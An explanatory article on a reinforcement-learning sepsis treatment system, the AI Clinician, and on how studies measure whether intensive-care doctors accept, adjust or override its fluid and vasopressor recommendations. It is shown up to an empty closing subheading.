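# How clinicians respond to reinforcement-learning treatment recommendations

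## What does a reinforcement-learning system recommend to an intensive-care doctor?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program learns which action to take in each situation to maximise reward over a sequence of decisions. In hospital care, the actions are treatments, the situations are patients' conditions, and the reward is usually survival. Intensive care suits the method because monitors and laboratory tests produce dense records and doctors adjust treatment many times a day. The best-known system recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and a doctor decides whether to give them. Since 2023, researchers in London and Pittsburgh have shown such recommendations to intensive-care clinicians and recorded how they responded.

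### Sepsis and its two treatments

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, puts the toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation fails. Blood vessels relax, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive too little blood.

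Antibiotics treat the infection. Meanwhile, doctors have two main ways to keep blood pressure up. They can give fluid, usually a salt solution through a drip, to add volume to the circulation. They can also give a vasopressor, such as noradrenaline (norepinephrine in the United States), which narrows the blood vessels, including the veins, and so pushes pooled blood back towards the heart. The usual starting target is a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of about 65 mmHg.

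Both fluids and vasopressors can do harm. Surplus fluid leaks into the tissues and makes them swell, which damages organs. If a patient is still short of fluid, a vasopressor may raise blood pressure to an acceptable level while blood flow through the smallest vessels gets worse. So a doctor has to decide how much of each to give and when to start the vasopressor, then decide again a few hours later when the patient's condition has changed.

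The guideline leaves much of this open. It suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or at least 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult. This is a conditional recommendation, meaning that most patients should get the fluid but doctors should weigh the circumstances. The panel could not recommend either a liberal or a restrictive approach to fluid for patients whose organs still lack blood after that. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* attributes this to the large differences between the trials' protocols. The guideline also suggests giving fluid first and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, based on evidence of very low certainty.

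Research has not settled whether starting vasopressors earlier is better. Hamadtalla and colleagues found two randomised trials of earlier vasopressors, and neither showed a benefit on its main outcome, although the treatment groups differed by one to two litres of fluid over the first day. Among the observational studies, four linked an earlier start to lower mortality, one linked it to higher mortality, and three found no association. These observational results are hard to interpret because the sickest patients tend to get vasopressors soonest. *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, a trial protocol, attributes the differences in how doctors in this field treat similar patients to the lack of solid data.

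### From hospital records to a policy

If thousands of doctors have treated similar patients differently, a program can compare the outcomes. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that does this, called the AI Clinician, which underlies much of the later research. The system used offline RL, meaning that it learned from recorded data alone, with no new trials on patients. The data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions of adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an anonymised database from a Boston teaching hospital.

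The developers first divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into 4-hour steps. Each step held 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment so far. They averaged heart rate over each step and totalled urine output. Four hours is a long time in septic shock, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that the interval was coarse in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They called it an initial compromise between the data available and the need to follow sudden changes.

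Next, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorted all these steps into 750 groups of similar readings, called "states". The model treats all patients in a state alike and uses no information about their history beyond what the 48 variables capture.

The developers defined five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible combinations. Level one is no dose, and the other four levels divide the doses that doctors had given into quartiles. The system received a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. A reward based on blood pressure would have given faster feedback, but Komorowski and colleagues argued that treatments that improve short-term readings have sometimes worsened long-term survival.

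With states, actions and rewards in place, the rest is counting and arithmetic. For each state *s* and action *a*, the program counts how often patients moved on to each possible next state *s′*, and turns the counts into probabilities, T(s′ | s, a). From these it computes a Q-value, the model's estimate of future reward if a given action is taken now and the policy is followed afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

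The sum runs over all possible next states. R is the reward on reaching the next state, which is zero unless the patient's record ends there, and V is the value of continuing from that state. The factor γ, here 0.99, reduces the value of a future reward by 1% for each step of delay. Patients' records averaged about 14 steps, so a reward of 100 for survival at the end is worth about 87 at the start.

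A policy is a rule that assigns an action, here a treatment, to each patient state. The program started with a random policy, calculated its Q-values, and switched every state to the action with the highest Q-value. It repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. The final policy is in effect a lookup table that gives one recommended treatment for each of 750 patient states.

As a safeguard against strange recommendations, the developers dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the records, so the program chooses only among treatments that doctors had used with some regularity. It can still recommend treatments that doctors rarely chose. Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 patient states, which leaves 237 states where they had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

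On average, the policy recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In a second set of records, from 128 American hospitals, patients were on a vasopressor 17% of the time; under the policy, they would have been on one 30% of the time. Mortality in that set was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the policy's. But critics dispute whether the policy is sound, and doctors have objected to some of its dose levels. The developers wrote in 2019 that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use.

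### One patient, from monitor to screen

In an invented case, a 64-year-old woman weighing 70 kg has pneumonia and septic shock. Over the past four hours her mean arterial pressure has averaged 58 mmHg and her heart rate 115, and she has passed only 80 mL of urine. Her lactate, which rises when the circulation is failing, is 3.8 mmol/L (a healthy level is below about 2). She has already had two litres of fluid and is on a small dose of noradrenaline, 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

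The program puts her readings on a common scale, so that a platelet count in the hundreds does not swamp a lactate of 3.8. It then measures how far she lies from the average patient of each of the 750 states and assigns her to the nearest, say state 412. The row for state 412 has 25 cells. Suppose 16 are blank because too few doctors ever tried those combinations. Four of the remaining nine might look like this, with invented Q-values:

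| Fluid over 4 hours | Noradrenaline (mcg/kg/min) | Q-value | Rough chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 530 mL | up to 0.08 | 38 | 69% |
| 180–530 mL | up to 0.08 | 46 | 73% |
| 180–530 mL | 0.08–0.22 | **52** | 76% |
| 50–180 mL | 0.08–0.22 | 50 | 75% |

The last column ignores the small discount for delay. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a Q-value of 52 corresponds to a survival chance of (52 + 100) / 200, or 76%.

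If 52 is the highest value in the row, the program recommends the third line, using the median dose within each range. Suppose those medians are 320 mL of fluid and 0.14 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline. With the fluid converted to an hourly rate, the screen shows 80 mL per hour of fluid and 0.14 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline. The recommended noradrenaline dose is nearly three times what this woman is receiving now.

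The winning action beats the next by two points, or one percentage point of survival, and that margin is estimated from however many past patients passed through state 412. Such near-ties are realistic. When Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, they noticed that it often gave several actions similar values. A plain display leaves this out and shows only the winning action. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed doctors the two doses as text, without a range or any measure of confidence.

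### Why there is no answer key

Suppose the woman's doctor distrusts the advice, gives a large volume of fluid and leaves the noradrenaline unchanged, and the woman dies. Changing the noradrenaline dose to 0.14 might have saved her, or she might have died anyway, or sooner. Nobody can check, because the doctor sees only the outcome of the treatment she received. The doctor would know just as little about the alternative if she had lived.

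Sivaraman and colleagues contrast treatment systems with diagnostic systems, such as software that reads X-rays. Diagnostic systems can learn from a known or expert-labelled truth, since a biopsy or a panel of experts can usually settle whether a tumour is present. Treatment systems have to infer good decisions from their average effects on outcomes. A randomised trial could establish that one policy saves more lives than another across a thousand patients, but not which dose is right for a particular patient at a particular time. Even a known outcome is weak evidence about any one decision, because survival depends on a dozen or more such decisions in a row.

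A reinforcement-learning system meant to improve on present care has to disagree with doctors sometimes, so it can't be judged simply by how often it matches what they do. Any particular disagreement may be an improvement or a mistake, and the two look alike at the bedside. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Advice that leads to better outcomes on average may be wrong for a particular patient, and it comes without the context that would help a doctor tell.

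Some doses are still harder to defend than others. Most intensive-care doctors would call it dangerous to steeply raise the vasopressor dose in a patient whose blood pressure is already high and whose infected heart valves leak, and Festor and colleagues used that case as an example of unsafe advice. Experts can agree about extreme cases like this one and still disagree about less extreme ones, which make up most real decisions.

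Because the correct treatments aren't known, researchers estimate a policy's value from old records. They commonly use weighted importance sampling, which averages the outcomes of past patients and gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. The result is an estimate of how patients would fare if doctors always followed the policy's advice.

### Whose advice did the doctors see?

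Experiments on doctors' responses used advice from different sources, which limits what each can show. Two used a trained RL policy. Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors doses from the original AI Clinician, trained on the 17,083 MIMIC-III patients. Sivaraman and colleagues retrained it by the same method on 18,143 patients from a later version of the database, MIMIC-IV. They checked that its estimated value, 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, was close to the original's. They presented it to participants only as "Sepsis-AI", in case some had followed the argument over the original.

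Festor and colleagues worked in a mock intensive-care ward and wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a model. The advice looked like an RL system's output, with hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, and one of the accompanying explanations described differences in Q-value. Doctors heard beforehand that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, and learned the truth afterwards. Inventing the advice let the researchers decide in advance which recommendations were unsafe, which they could not have done so cleanly with a real policy. However, the experiment cannot show how often a trained policy would recommend unsafe doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19 of the same doctors, so it does not count as a separate experiment.

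The largest and most recent experiment, reported by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did not use reinforcement learning. Their model finds the 100 most similar 4-hour periods in the MIMIC-IV records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends whichever of 12 treatment plans was followed by the fewest in-hospital deaths. It has no Q-values and does not work out the best sequence of later steps. Doctors still see much the same kind of advice, a fluid and vasopressor plan from a program that learned from old records, so the experiment is relevant to how they handle such advice, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of RL policies.

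| Study | Year | Clinicians | Setting | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 2023 | 24 intensive-care clinicians: 15 attending (senior) physicians, 6 advanced practice providers, 3 fellows in training | Think-aloud sessions by video call, 4 cases each | **Trained RL policy:** AI Clinician, retrained on MIMIC-IV |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 2023 | 86 intensive-care doctors: 31 senior, 42 intermediate, 13 junior | On-screen vignettes, 16 each | **Trained RL policy:** the original AI Clinician |
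| Festor and colleagues | 2025 | 38 intensive-care physicians, junior and senior | Simulation suite, 6 scenarios each | **Invented by the researchers** to resemble RL advice |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 2026 | 228 US critical-care physicians | Online vignettes, 4 to 6 each | **Non-RL model:** nearest-neighbour death rates from MIMIC-IV |

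## How can acceptance and override be measured when no answer is known to be right?

Suppose a patient is receiving 100 ml of fluid per hour. A doctor plans to raise this to 250, sees a recommendation of 500, and settles on 300. She adds that she would not step in if the system were about to give 500 by itself. Whether she accepted the advice depends on the measure. If only an exact match counts as acceptance, she overrode it. If researchers record only the direction of change, she agreed, since she and the system both wanted more fluid, but she had wanted more before she saw the advice. If they record how far she moved, she went a fifth of the way from her planned dose to the recommended one. She thought 500 was the wrong dose but not a dangerous one, since she would have let the system give it.

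Since nobody can check which dose was right, researchers rely on several other measures, and these can give different verdicts on the same decision.

### Matching the advice

Concordance is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason for the match. Researchers can calculate it in almost any study because it requires only a final decision, but the result depends on what they count as a match. For example, one of the AI Clinician's fluid levels runs from 180 to 530 mL over four hours. When the system recommends this level, a doctor who gives 190 mL or 520 mL matches the recommendation, but one who gives 540 mL does not.

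Sivaraman and colleagues' 2023 think-aloud study used a coarser rule. For each treatment, clinicians chose only whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers counted full concordance when the choices for both treatments matched the advice, and "any" concordance when at least one did.

A concordance rate means little without knowing how often unaided doctors choose the same treatment. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors choose a treatment after seeing it recommended, and 35 of 100 similar doctors choose it unaided. The net effect is five doctors, or about 8% of the 65 who would otherwise have chosen something else. That could mean 15 doctors switched to the recommended treatment and 10 switched away from it. If only 5 of the unaided doctors had chosen the treatment, the same 40% would be evidence of strong influence.

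The 2023 study's results were close to this example, with concordance of about 42% with advice and 33% without. The unaided figure represents eight matches in only 24 decisions. Every clinician made the unaided decision before seeing the system, so growing familiarity with the task may have affected the comparison. The researchers also deliberately chose cases in which the advice differed from what doctors in the records most often did, which probably makes concordance lower than it would be in ordinary use.

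The researchers also compared decisions with what most of the study's senior physicians chose unaided. Full agreement with that majority was 63% without advice and 50% with it, a drop that was not statistically significant. Of the 36 advised decisions that departed from the majority, only six fully matched the system. If the drop is real, the advice moved clinicians away from the usual choice, usually without bringing them to the recommended one, and a count of matches with the advice would miss most of that influence.

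### How far the dose moved

Because doses are numbers, researchers can measure how far a doctor's dose moves toward the AI's recommendation, as well as whether the two match. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, argued that yes-or-no measures of trust do not suit a system like the AI Clinician, because a doctor who disagrees with it can choose any dose between their own and the one it recommends.

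One approach is to compare groups. Nagendran and colleagues showed the same patient to some doctors with advice and to others without, and took the difference in dose between the groups as the shift. Doctors don't have to choose a dose before seeing the advice, which is probably closer to how they would use such software on a ward. But this method can't show what a doctor who saw the advice would have prescribed without it. If the average dose is 300 ml/h among 20 doctors with advice and 250 ml/h among those without, all 20 may have added 50 ml/h, or four may have added 250 ml/h each while 16 ignored the advice.

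Nagendran and colleagues reported absolute shifts, so a decrease of 50 ml/h counts the same as an increase of 50 ml/h. This keeps increases for one patient from cancelling decreases for another, but it also counts movement away from the advice as influence. Chance alone can produce an absolute shift. If doctors' doses for a patient had a standard deviation of 150 ml/h, the mean doses of two groups of 20 doctors who saw no advice would still differ by about 38 ml/h on average. An absolute shift should therefore be compared with the shift expected by chance, rather than with zero.

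Shafti and colleagues instead asked each participant for an answer before and after showing the recommendation, and called the difference the "response shift". Their 167 online participants predicted school pupils' grades from background data. Because the actual grades were known, the researchers could also check whether the advice helped. Participants' errors fell significantly after advice from a good model but not after advice from a poor one. In sepsis, researchers can measure only the size of the shift because no answer is known to be right. Shafti and colleagues treat the shift as a measure of trust, but a doctor may also change an answer because surprising advice prompted a second look at the chart.

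The weight of advice divides this shift by the distance between the doctor's first dose and the recommended one:

Weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

The doctor who went from 250 to 300 ml/h after seeing a recommendation of 500 changed her dose by 50 out of a possible 250, which is a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means that she kept her dose, and 1 means that she adopted the advice. Because the weight is a ratio, it can be compared between fluids, measured in millilitres, and noradrenaline, measured in micrograms. But it doesn't show the size of the change. A weight of 0.2 is a change of 50 ml/h when the gap is 250, and 200 ml/h when the gap is 1,000. In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, the weight did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, although doctors were far more willing to stop the unsafe advice.

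The formula breaks down when the advice nearly equals the initial dose:

| Initial dose (ml/h) | Advice | Final dose | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 500 | 300 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 255 | 260 | 2 |
| 250 | 255 | 240 | −2 |
| 250 | 250 | 260 | undefined (division by zero) |

In the last three rows, the doctor and the system nearly agree, and the doctor changes the dose by only 10 ml/h. A few such cases can distort an average. If nine doctors have a weight of 0.2 and one has −2, the mean is −0.02, which is about what it would be if all ten had ignored the advice.

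A common remedy is to set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0, as Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. The second row of the table then counts as complete adoption and the third as complete disregard, although the two final doses are only 20 ml/h apart. Leaving out near-ties is no better, because it removes the doctors who already agreed with the system. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, propose a regression that estimates across all decisions at once how much final answers depend on initial answers and on the advice, and allows people to differ. Because it does not divide by the gap between the initial answer and the advice, near-ties do not particularly distort its estimates.

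A weight of 0 is also ambiguous, because a doctor who was reassured by the recommendation and a doctor who never looked at it both score 0. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals and then saw advice that was 5% to 75% away from their own estimate. When the advice was closest, they kept their first estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. Estimating distances is very different from treating septic shock, but a clinician in the 2023 think-aloud study described the same effect, saying that the recommendation "made me feel better about that decision".

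Asking doctors twice can itself affect their second answer. Some may defend a dose once they have committed to it, and others may change it just because someone asked again. Festor and colleagues had no condition in which doctors answered twice without advice, so some of the changes in dose they recorded may have come from being asked again rather than from the advice.

Each weight also covers only one drug. A doctor who adopts the recommended fluid dose and ignores the recommended noradrenaline dose has weights of 1 and 0. These average 0.5, the same as for a doctor who moves halfway toward both recommendations.

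### Near misses on a treatment grid

In their 2026 experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues measured how far a doctor's whole treatment plan was from the plans the system listed. They placed the plans on a grid with four options for fluid (diuretics, which remove fluid; none; up to a litre; more than a litre) and three for vasopressors (none, one, several). They labelled a doctor's plan "Mentioned" if the system had listed it, "Adjacent" if it matched a listed plan on one treatment and was one step away on the other, and "Other" if it was further away. For example, if the advice is up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, more than a litre with one vasopressor is Adjacent, and more than a litre with no vasopressor is Other.

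This picks up partial acceptance that a yes-or-no count would record as rejection. But doctors often choose a plan next to the recommended one by chance. A plan in the middle of the grid has four neighbours among the other 11 cells, and a plan in a corner has two. Among doctors who saw a single recommended treatment, 33.2% chose an Adjacent plan, compared with 33.3% of unaided decisions, so the first figure alone is not evidence that doctors adapted the advice.

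An unchanged share also does not prove that doctors' choices stayed the same. In the same comparison, exact matches rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. Some doctors may have moved from a neighbouring plan to the recommended one while others moved from more distant plans to neighbouring ones. The steps also differ in clinical size, since a change from 900 to 1,100 mL crosses a line on the grid while the much larger change from 100 to 900 mL stays within one cell.

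### Disagreeing with a dose and thinking it dangerous

None of these measures separates a doctor who would have preferred a different dose from one who is alarmed by the recommended dose. Festor and colleagues therefore asked doctors how far they agreed with the recommendation, on a five-point scale, and whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended dose automatically. A doctor who would give 250 ml/h might let a recommendation of 350 ml/h go ahead despite disagreeing with it, but stop one of 1,500 ml/h.

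The stop question comes closest to measuring an override in the everyday sense, but it is hypothetical, and a doctor who would stop a dose may be wrong about the danger. The stop rate for unsafe advice is also hard to interpret alone, because a doctor who stops everything scores 100%. Researchers also need the stop rate for safe advice, which requires them to first decide which recommendations are safe.

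An earlier pilot separated agreement from acceptability in a different way. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, showed three intensive-care consultants the records of 10 patients, without any advice, and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. For each dose, the consultants gave a best estimate and a variance to express their uncertainty. The researchers then compared these answers with the doses in the records, the AI Clinician's doses, and those of a newer policy that uses the patient's whole history.

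The P-score, which Li and colleagues interpret as agreement, is the average probability that the consultants' stated distributions give to a dose. The C-score, which they interpret as clinical acceptability, is the proportion of consultants whose 99% range includes the dose (in the formula, a probability density of at least 0.01). If a consultant answers 250 ml/h with a standard deviation of 50, the 99% range runs from about 121 to 379, so doses of 250 and 330 both count as acceptable. But the probability density at 330 is only about 28% of the density at 250, so 330 gets a much lower P-score.

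| | Doses in the records | AI Clinician | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: P-score | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Fluid: C-score | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| Fluid: acceptable to no consultant | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Vasopressor: P-score | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.488 |
| Vasopressor: C-score | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.644 |
| Vasopressor: acceptable to no consultant | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

For fluid, the AI Clinician's doses were slightly further from the consultants' own choices than the recorded doses were, but were acceptable to slightly more of the consultants. Its vasopressor doses did badly on both measures, and almost a quarter fell outside all three consultants' ranges. However, 13% of the fluid doses doctors actually gave also fell outside all three ranges, which Li and colleagues suggest may reflect events missing from the data. With three consultants and 10 patients, the small differences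 could easily be due to chance. Asking doctors for a range is still a good idea, because it shows which disagreements matter. The pilot could not measure acceptance or override, though, because nobody saw a recommendation.

Researchers can also ask experts to judge the decisions. In 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues had five specialists rate every possible treatment without seeing the system's output. Of all these measures, only expert ratings assess whether a decision was good, not just whether it changed. They cannot show whether the patient would have lived, and Sivaraman and colleagues call them an imperfect proxy for survival. Also, if a policy recommends a better treatment that the panel distrusts, doctors who follow it will get low ratings.

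### Two meanings of "clinician agreement"

Many papers on RL for sepsis report "clinician agreement" without showing advice to any clinician. They compare the policy's choices with the treatments in old records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, defines "Policy-Clinician Agreement" as how often the policy picks the action that the clinician took in the same state.

In *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), Lan, Yu and Charles trained neural networks on MIMIC-III records and then distilled the resulting policies into short decision trees that people can read. They reported that clinician agreement rose from 0.231 to 0.906. "Agreement" here is much more likely to mean a match with recorded treatments than doctors' acceptance of the advice, because the gain came from adding behaviour cloning, a training method that rewards the network for copying what the doctors in the data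 did.

A high match with treatment records can make a policy seem more plausible, but it doesn't show what doctors would do when the policy's recommendation differs from their own choice. If a policy recommends what doctors would have chosen anyway in 90% of cases, they could reject its advice in all of the other 10% and agreement would still be 90%.

Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 experiment reported both kinds of figure for one system. The system's recommendations matched the recorded fluid decision 67.6% of the time and the recorded vasopressor decision 90.5% of the time. On the study's vignettes, unaided physicians chose the single recommended plan in 8.0% of decisions. These figures are not directly comparable, because the vignettes were deliberately complex and a match on them required both treatments to agree. Still, the match rates with recorded decisions would have been a poor guide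 to how often unaided physicians chose the recommended plan on the vignettes.

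## How far does the advice move the doses that doctors prescribe?

At Imperial College London, Nagendran and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far with advice from a trained RL policy, the AI Clinician. Doctors who saw its recommended doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed from the unaided rate by 90 ml/h on average. Their vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 mcg/kg/min. Ordinary differences between doctors account for part of both figures, and perhaps most of the fluid figure.

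### Eighty-six doctors and 24 patients

The 86 doctors had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each spent about 45 minutes at a computer working through 16 patients, choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor for each patient's next hour. The screen looked much like the electronic records that British intensive-care units use. The first four patients were the same for everyone and served as practice, which left 12 for the main experiment.

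The researchers chose 24 patients from the MIMIC-III records, half of them by hand. In three of these 12 cases, both of the AI Clinician's doses resembled what the patient's doctors had given. In another three only the vasopressor dose did, in three only the fluid dose did, and in three neither did. For the other 12, the researchers sorted the whole database into 12 clusters and took a patient from near the centre of each. These patients were less sick and more typical. Because the researchers deliberately included disagreement in the hand-picked cases, the average shift in prescribed doses describes this mix of patients and may be different in routine care.

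Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In the first, the doctor saw only the patient's data. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states, and the second condition added a plot of the doses that doctors in the records had given to patients in the same state. The third showed the AI Clinician's two recommended doses as text, and the fourth added a short explanation of them. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in all four conditions, so the advice did not noticeably change how long they took.

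### The average shift

| Absolute shift from the unaided dose | After seeing other doctors' doses | After seeing the AI's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, mean (standard deviation) | 70 ml/h (86), p = 0.872 | 90 ml/h (83), p = 0.002 |
| Vasopressor, mean (standard deviation) | 0.04 mcg/kg/min (0.06), p = 0.201 | 0.05 mcg/kg/min (0.09), p = 0.010 |

Adding the explanation to the AI's dose made almost no difference to the shifts.

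At face value, these changes are substantial. An extra 90 mL/h is 360 mL over four hours, about the width of the AI Clinician's fluid level that runs from 180 to 530 mL. A vasopressor dose of 0.05 mcg/kg/min is the entire dose that the woman with pneumonia was receiving in the earlier invented case.

But absolute shifts include chance differences, and the p-values suggest roughly how much of the fluid shift is ordinary variation. A test of whether the average shift differs from zero would have given a p-value below 0.001, not 0.872, because a mean of 70 ml/h with a standard deviation of 86 across 24 patients is about four standard errors from zero. The numbers make sense if the researchers measured how far each prescription was from the average unaided dose, then tested whether that distance was greater for advised doctors than for unaided ones. In that case, unaided doctors were about 70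 ml/h from their own average, and the AI's advice added something like 20 ml/h. That is 80 ml over four hours, which is small compared with the litres of fluid that patients with septic shock receive.

The tests may instead have counted increases in dose as positive and decreases as negative, so that increases for some patients cancelled decreases for others. The average can then change little even when advice changes many decisions. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, gave cancer doctors RL advice on radiotherapy doses partway through treatment. Doctors changed 57% of their lung cancer doses and 47% of their liver cancer doses after seeing it, yet most tests found no significant change in the average dose. On either reading, 90 ml/h overstates how much the AI Clinician's advice changed fluid doses.

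The evidence that the advice had some effect is stronger for fluid than for vasopressors. In *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors*, Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal (2022) reported an earlier analysis of the experiment, with 85 doctors and 16 patients, in which the AI's advice significantly changed fluid doses but not vasopressor doses. The 2023 analysis made six comparisons with the unaided doses without adjusting for the number of tests. A standard correction (Bonferroni) would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The fluid result would still be significant and the vasopressor result would narrowly miss the threshold, although the vasopressor result with an explanation (p = 0.002) would remain significant.

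In Festor and colleagues' mock ward, doctors shifted fluid doses by 80 ml/h on average after safe recommendations, but vasopressor doses by only 0.01 mcg/kg/min. Across safe and unsafe advice, doctors changed a prescription in 46% of trials, so the averages include many doses that did not change.

Both experiments asked for a fixed dose for the next hour, whereas a doctor on a ward can try a dose, watch the blood pressure and change it. Festor and colleagues also point out that intensive-care doctors seldom prescribe hourly doses directly. They usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and a nurse adjusts the drug to reach it. Suppose the AI's advice persuades a doctor to start noradrenaline at 0.14 mcg/kg/min instead of 0.09. If the nurse then adjusts it to the same target, the patient may receive much the same dose either way. The shift measured in these experiments could therefore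 be larger than the change in the dose a patient receives.

### Did doctors trust the AI more than their colleagues?

Nagendran and colleagues included other doctors' doses to find out whether doctors want more context, whatever its source. They concluded that the AI's suggestions influenced doctors more than their peers' doses did. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the two conditions differed in much more than the source.

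The peer doses were ones that past doctors had actually given, so they differed in size from the AI's doses. Suppose unaided doctors would give a patient 150 ml/h, past doctors typically gave 140, and the AI recommends 300. Doctors who trust both sources equally, and move a third of the way toward whatever dose they see, will shift by about 3 ml/h after seeing the peer doses and 50 ml/h after seeing the AI's. The AI also gave a single number, whereas the plot showed the whole spread of past doses, and a doctor could probably find her own preferred dose somewhere in it. And the "peers" were doctors in Boston between 2001 and 2012, whose habits may not have persuaded British doctors a decade or two later.

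A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the two conditions differ. The gap between them was 20 ml/h for fluid and 0.01 mcg/kg/min for vasopressors, with standard deviations several times as large. A better test would be to show doctors the same dose and tell half of them that it came from colleagues and half that it came from an AI.

### Closer together or further apart

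One hope for such systems is that they will make care more uniform, since physicians who see the same recommendation might make more similar decisions. There is plenty of variation to reduce. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the unaided physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each patient, out of 14 to 16 on offer.

In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, advised doctors' doses varied less than unaided doctors' doses when the recommended dose was below what unaided doctors gave, and varied more when it was above. The pattern held for both peer doses and the AI's, and it also appeared in the 2022 analysis. The researchers plotted the two drugs together on a normalised scale, so the size of the effect in ml/h is unclear.

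Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Let *w* be a doctor's weight of advice, and assume that it does not depend on the dose she would have given unaided. Then:

Variance with advice = average of (1 − w)² × unaided variance + variance of w × (advised dose − average unaided dose)²

The first term shows doctors moving toward a common number, which brings them together. The second shows those who follow the advice moving away from those who don't, and it grows with the square of the gap. Suppose unaided doses average 150 ml/h with a standard deviation of 100, half the doctors ignore any advice, and the other half go halfway toward it:

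| Recommended dose | Average dose with advice | Standard deviation with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ml/h | 113 ml/h | 88 ml/h |
| 150 ml/h | 150 ml/h | 79 ml/h |
| 500 ml/h | 238 ml/h | 118 ml/h |

The doctors' doses spread out only in the last row. Doctors may respond to advice in the same way in all three rows, with the wider spread arising because the advice can be up to 350 ml/h above the usual dose but no more than 150 ml/h below it. They may also disagree more about raising a dose than about lowering one. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

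If the same pattern held on a ward, the AI Clinician's recommendations of less fluid and more vasopressor would tend to make doctors' fluid doses more similar and their vasopressor doses more varied. This is speculative, because doctors elsewhere may start from different doses than those in the American records. More similar doses would not prove that care had improved, because doctors can converge on a worse dose.

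Other evidence on standardisation is mixed. *Do decision support systems influence variation in prescription?* (De Jong, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) studied Dutch family doctors whose software suggested drugs from professional guidelines. The 44 doctors who used it daily prescribed a suggested drug 89% of the time, against 75% for the 43 who did not use it. Yet their prescriptions were just as varied. The software listed four drugs per diagnosis on average, so a doctor could follow it and still vary. However, the study measured variation by how far each doctor concentrated on a few drugs for a given diagnosis. This is poor evidence about differences between doctors, because the measure would show no variation if every doctor always prescribed one drug but each chose a different one.

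In the radiotherapy experiment, Niraula and colleagues found that doctors agreed more after seeing the advice. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients rather than disagreement between doctors. It rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer, so most of the variation still came from disagreement between doctors. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only eight or nine doctors and as many patients for each cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the assisted lung cancer figure runs from 0.04 to 0.58. The doctors also saw predicted tumour control and side effects across the range of possible doses, which could have made their choices more similar even if they ignored the recommended dose.

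### Which doctors followed the advice?

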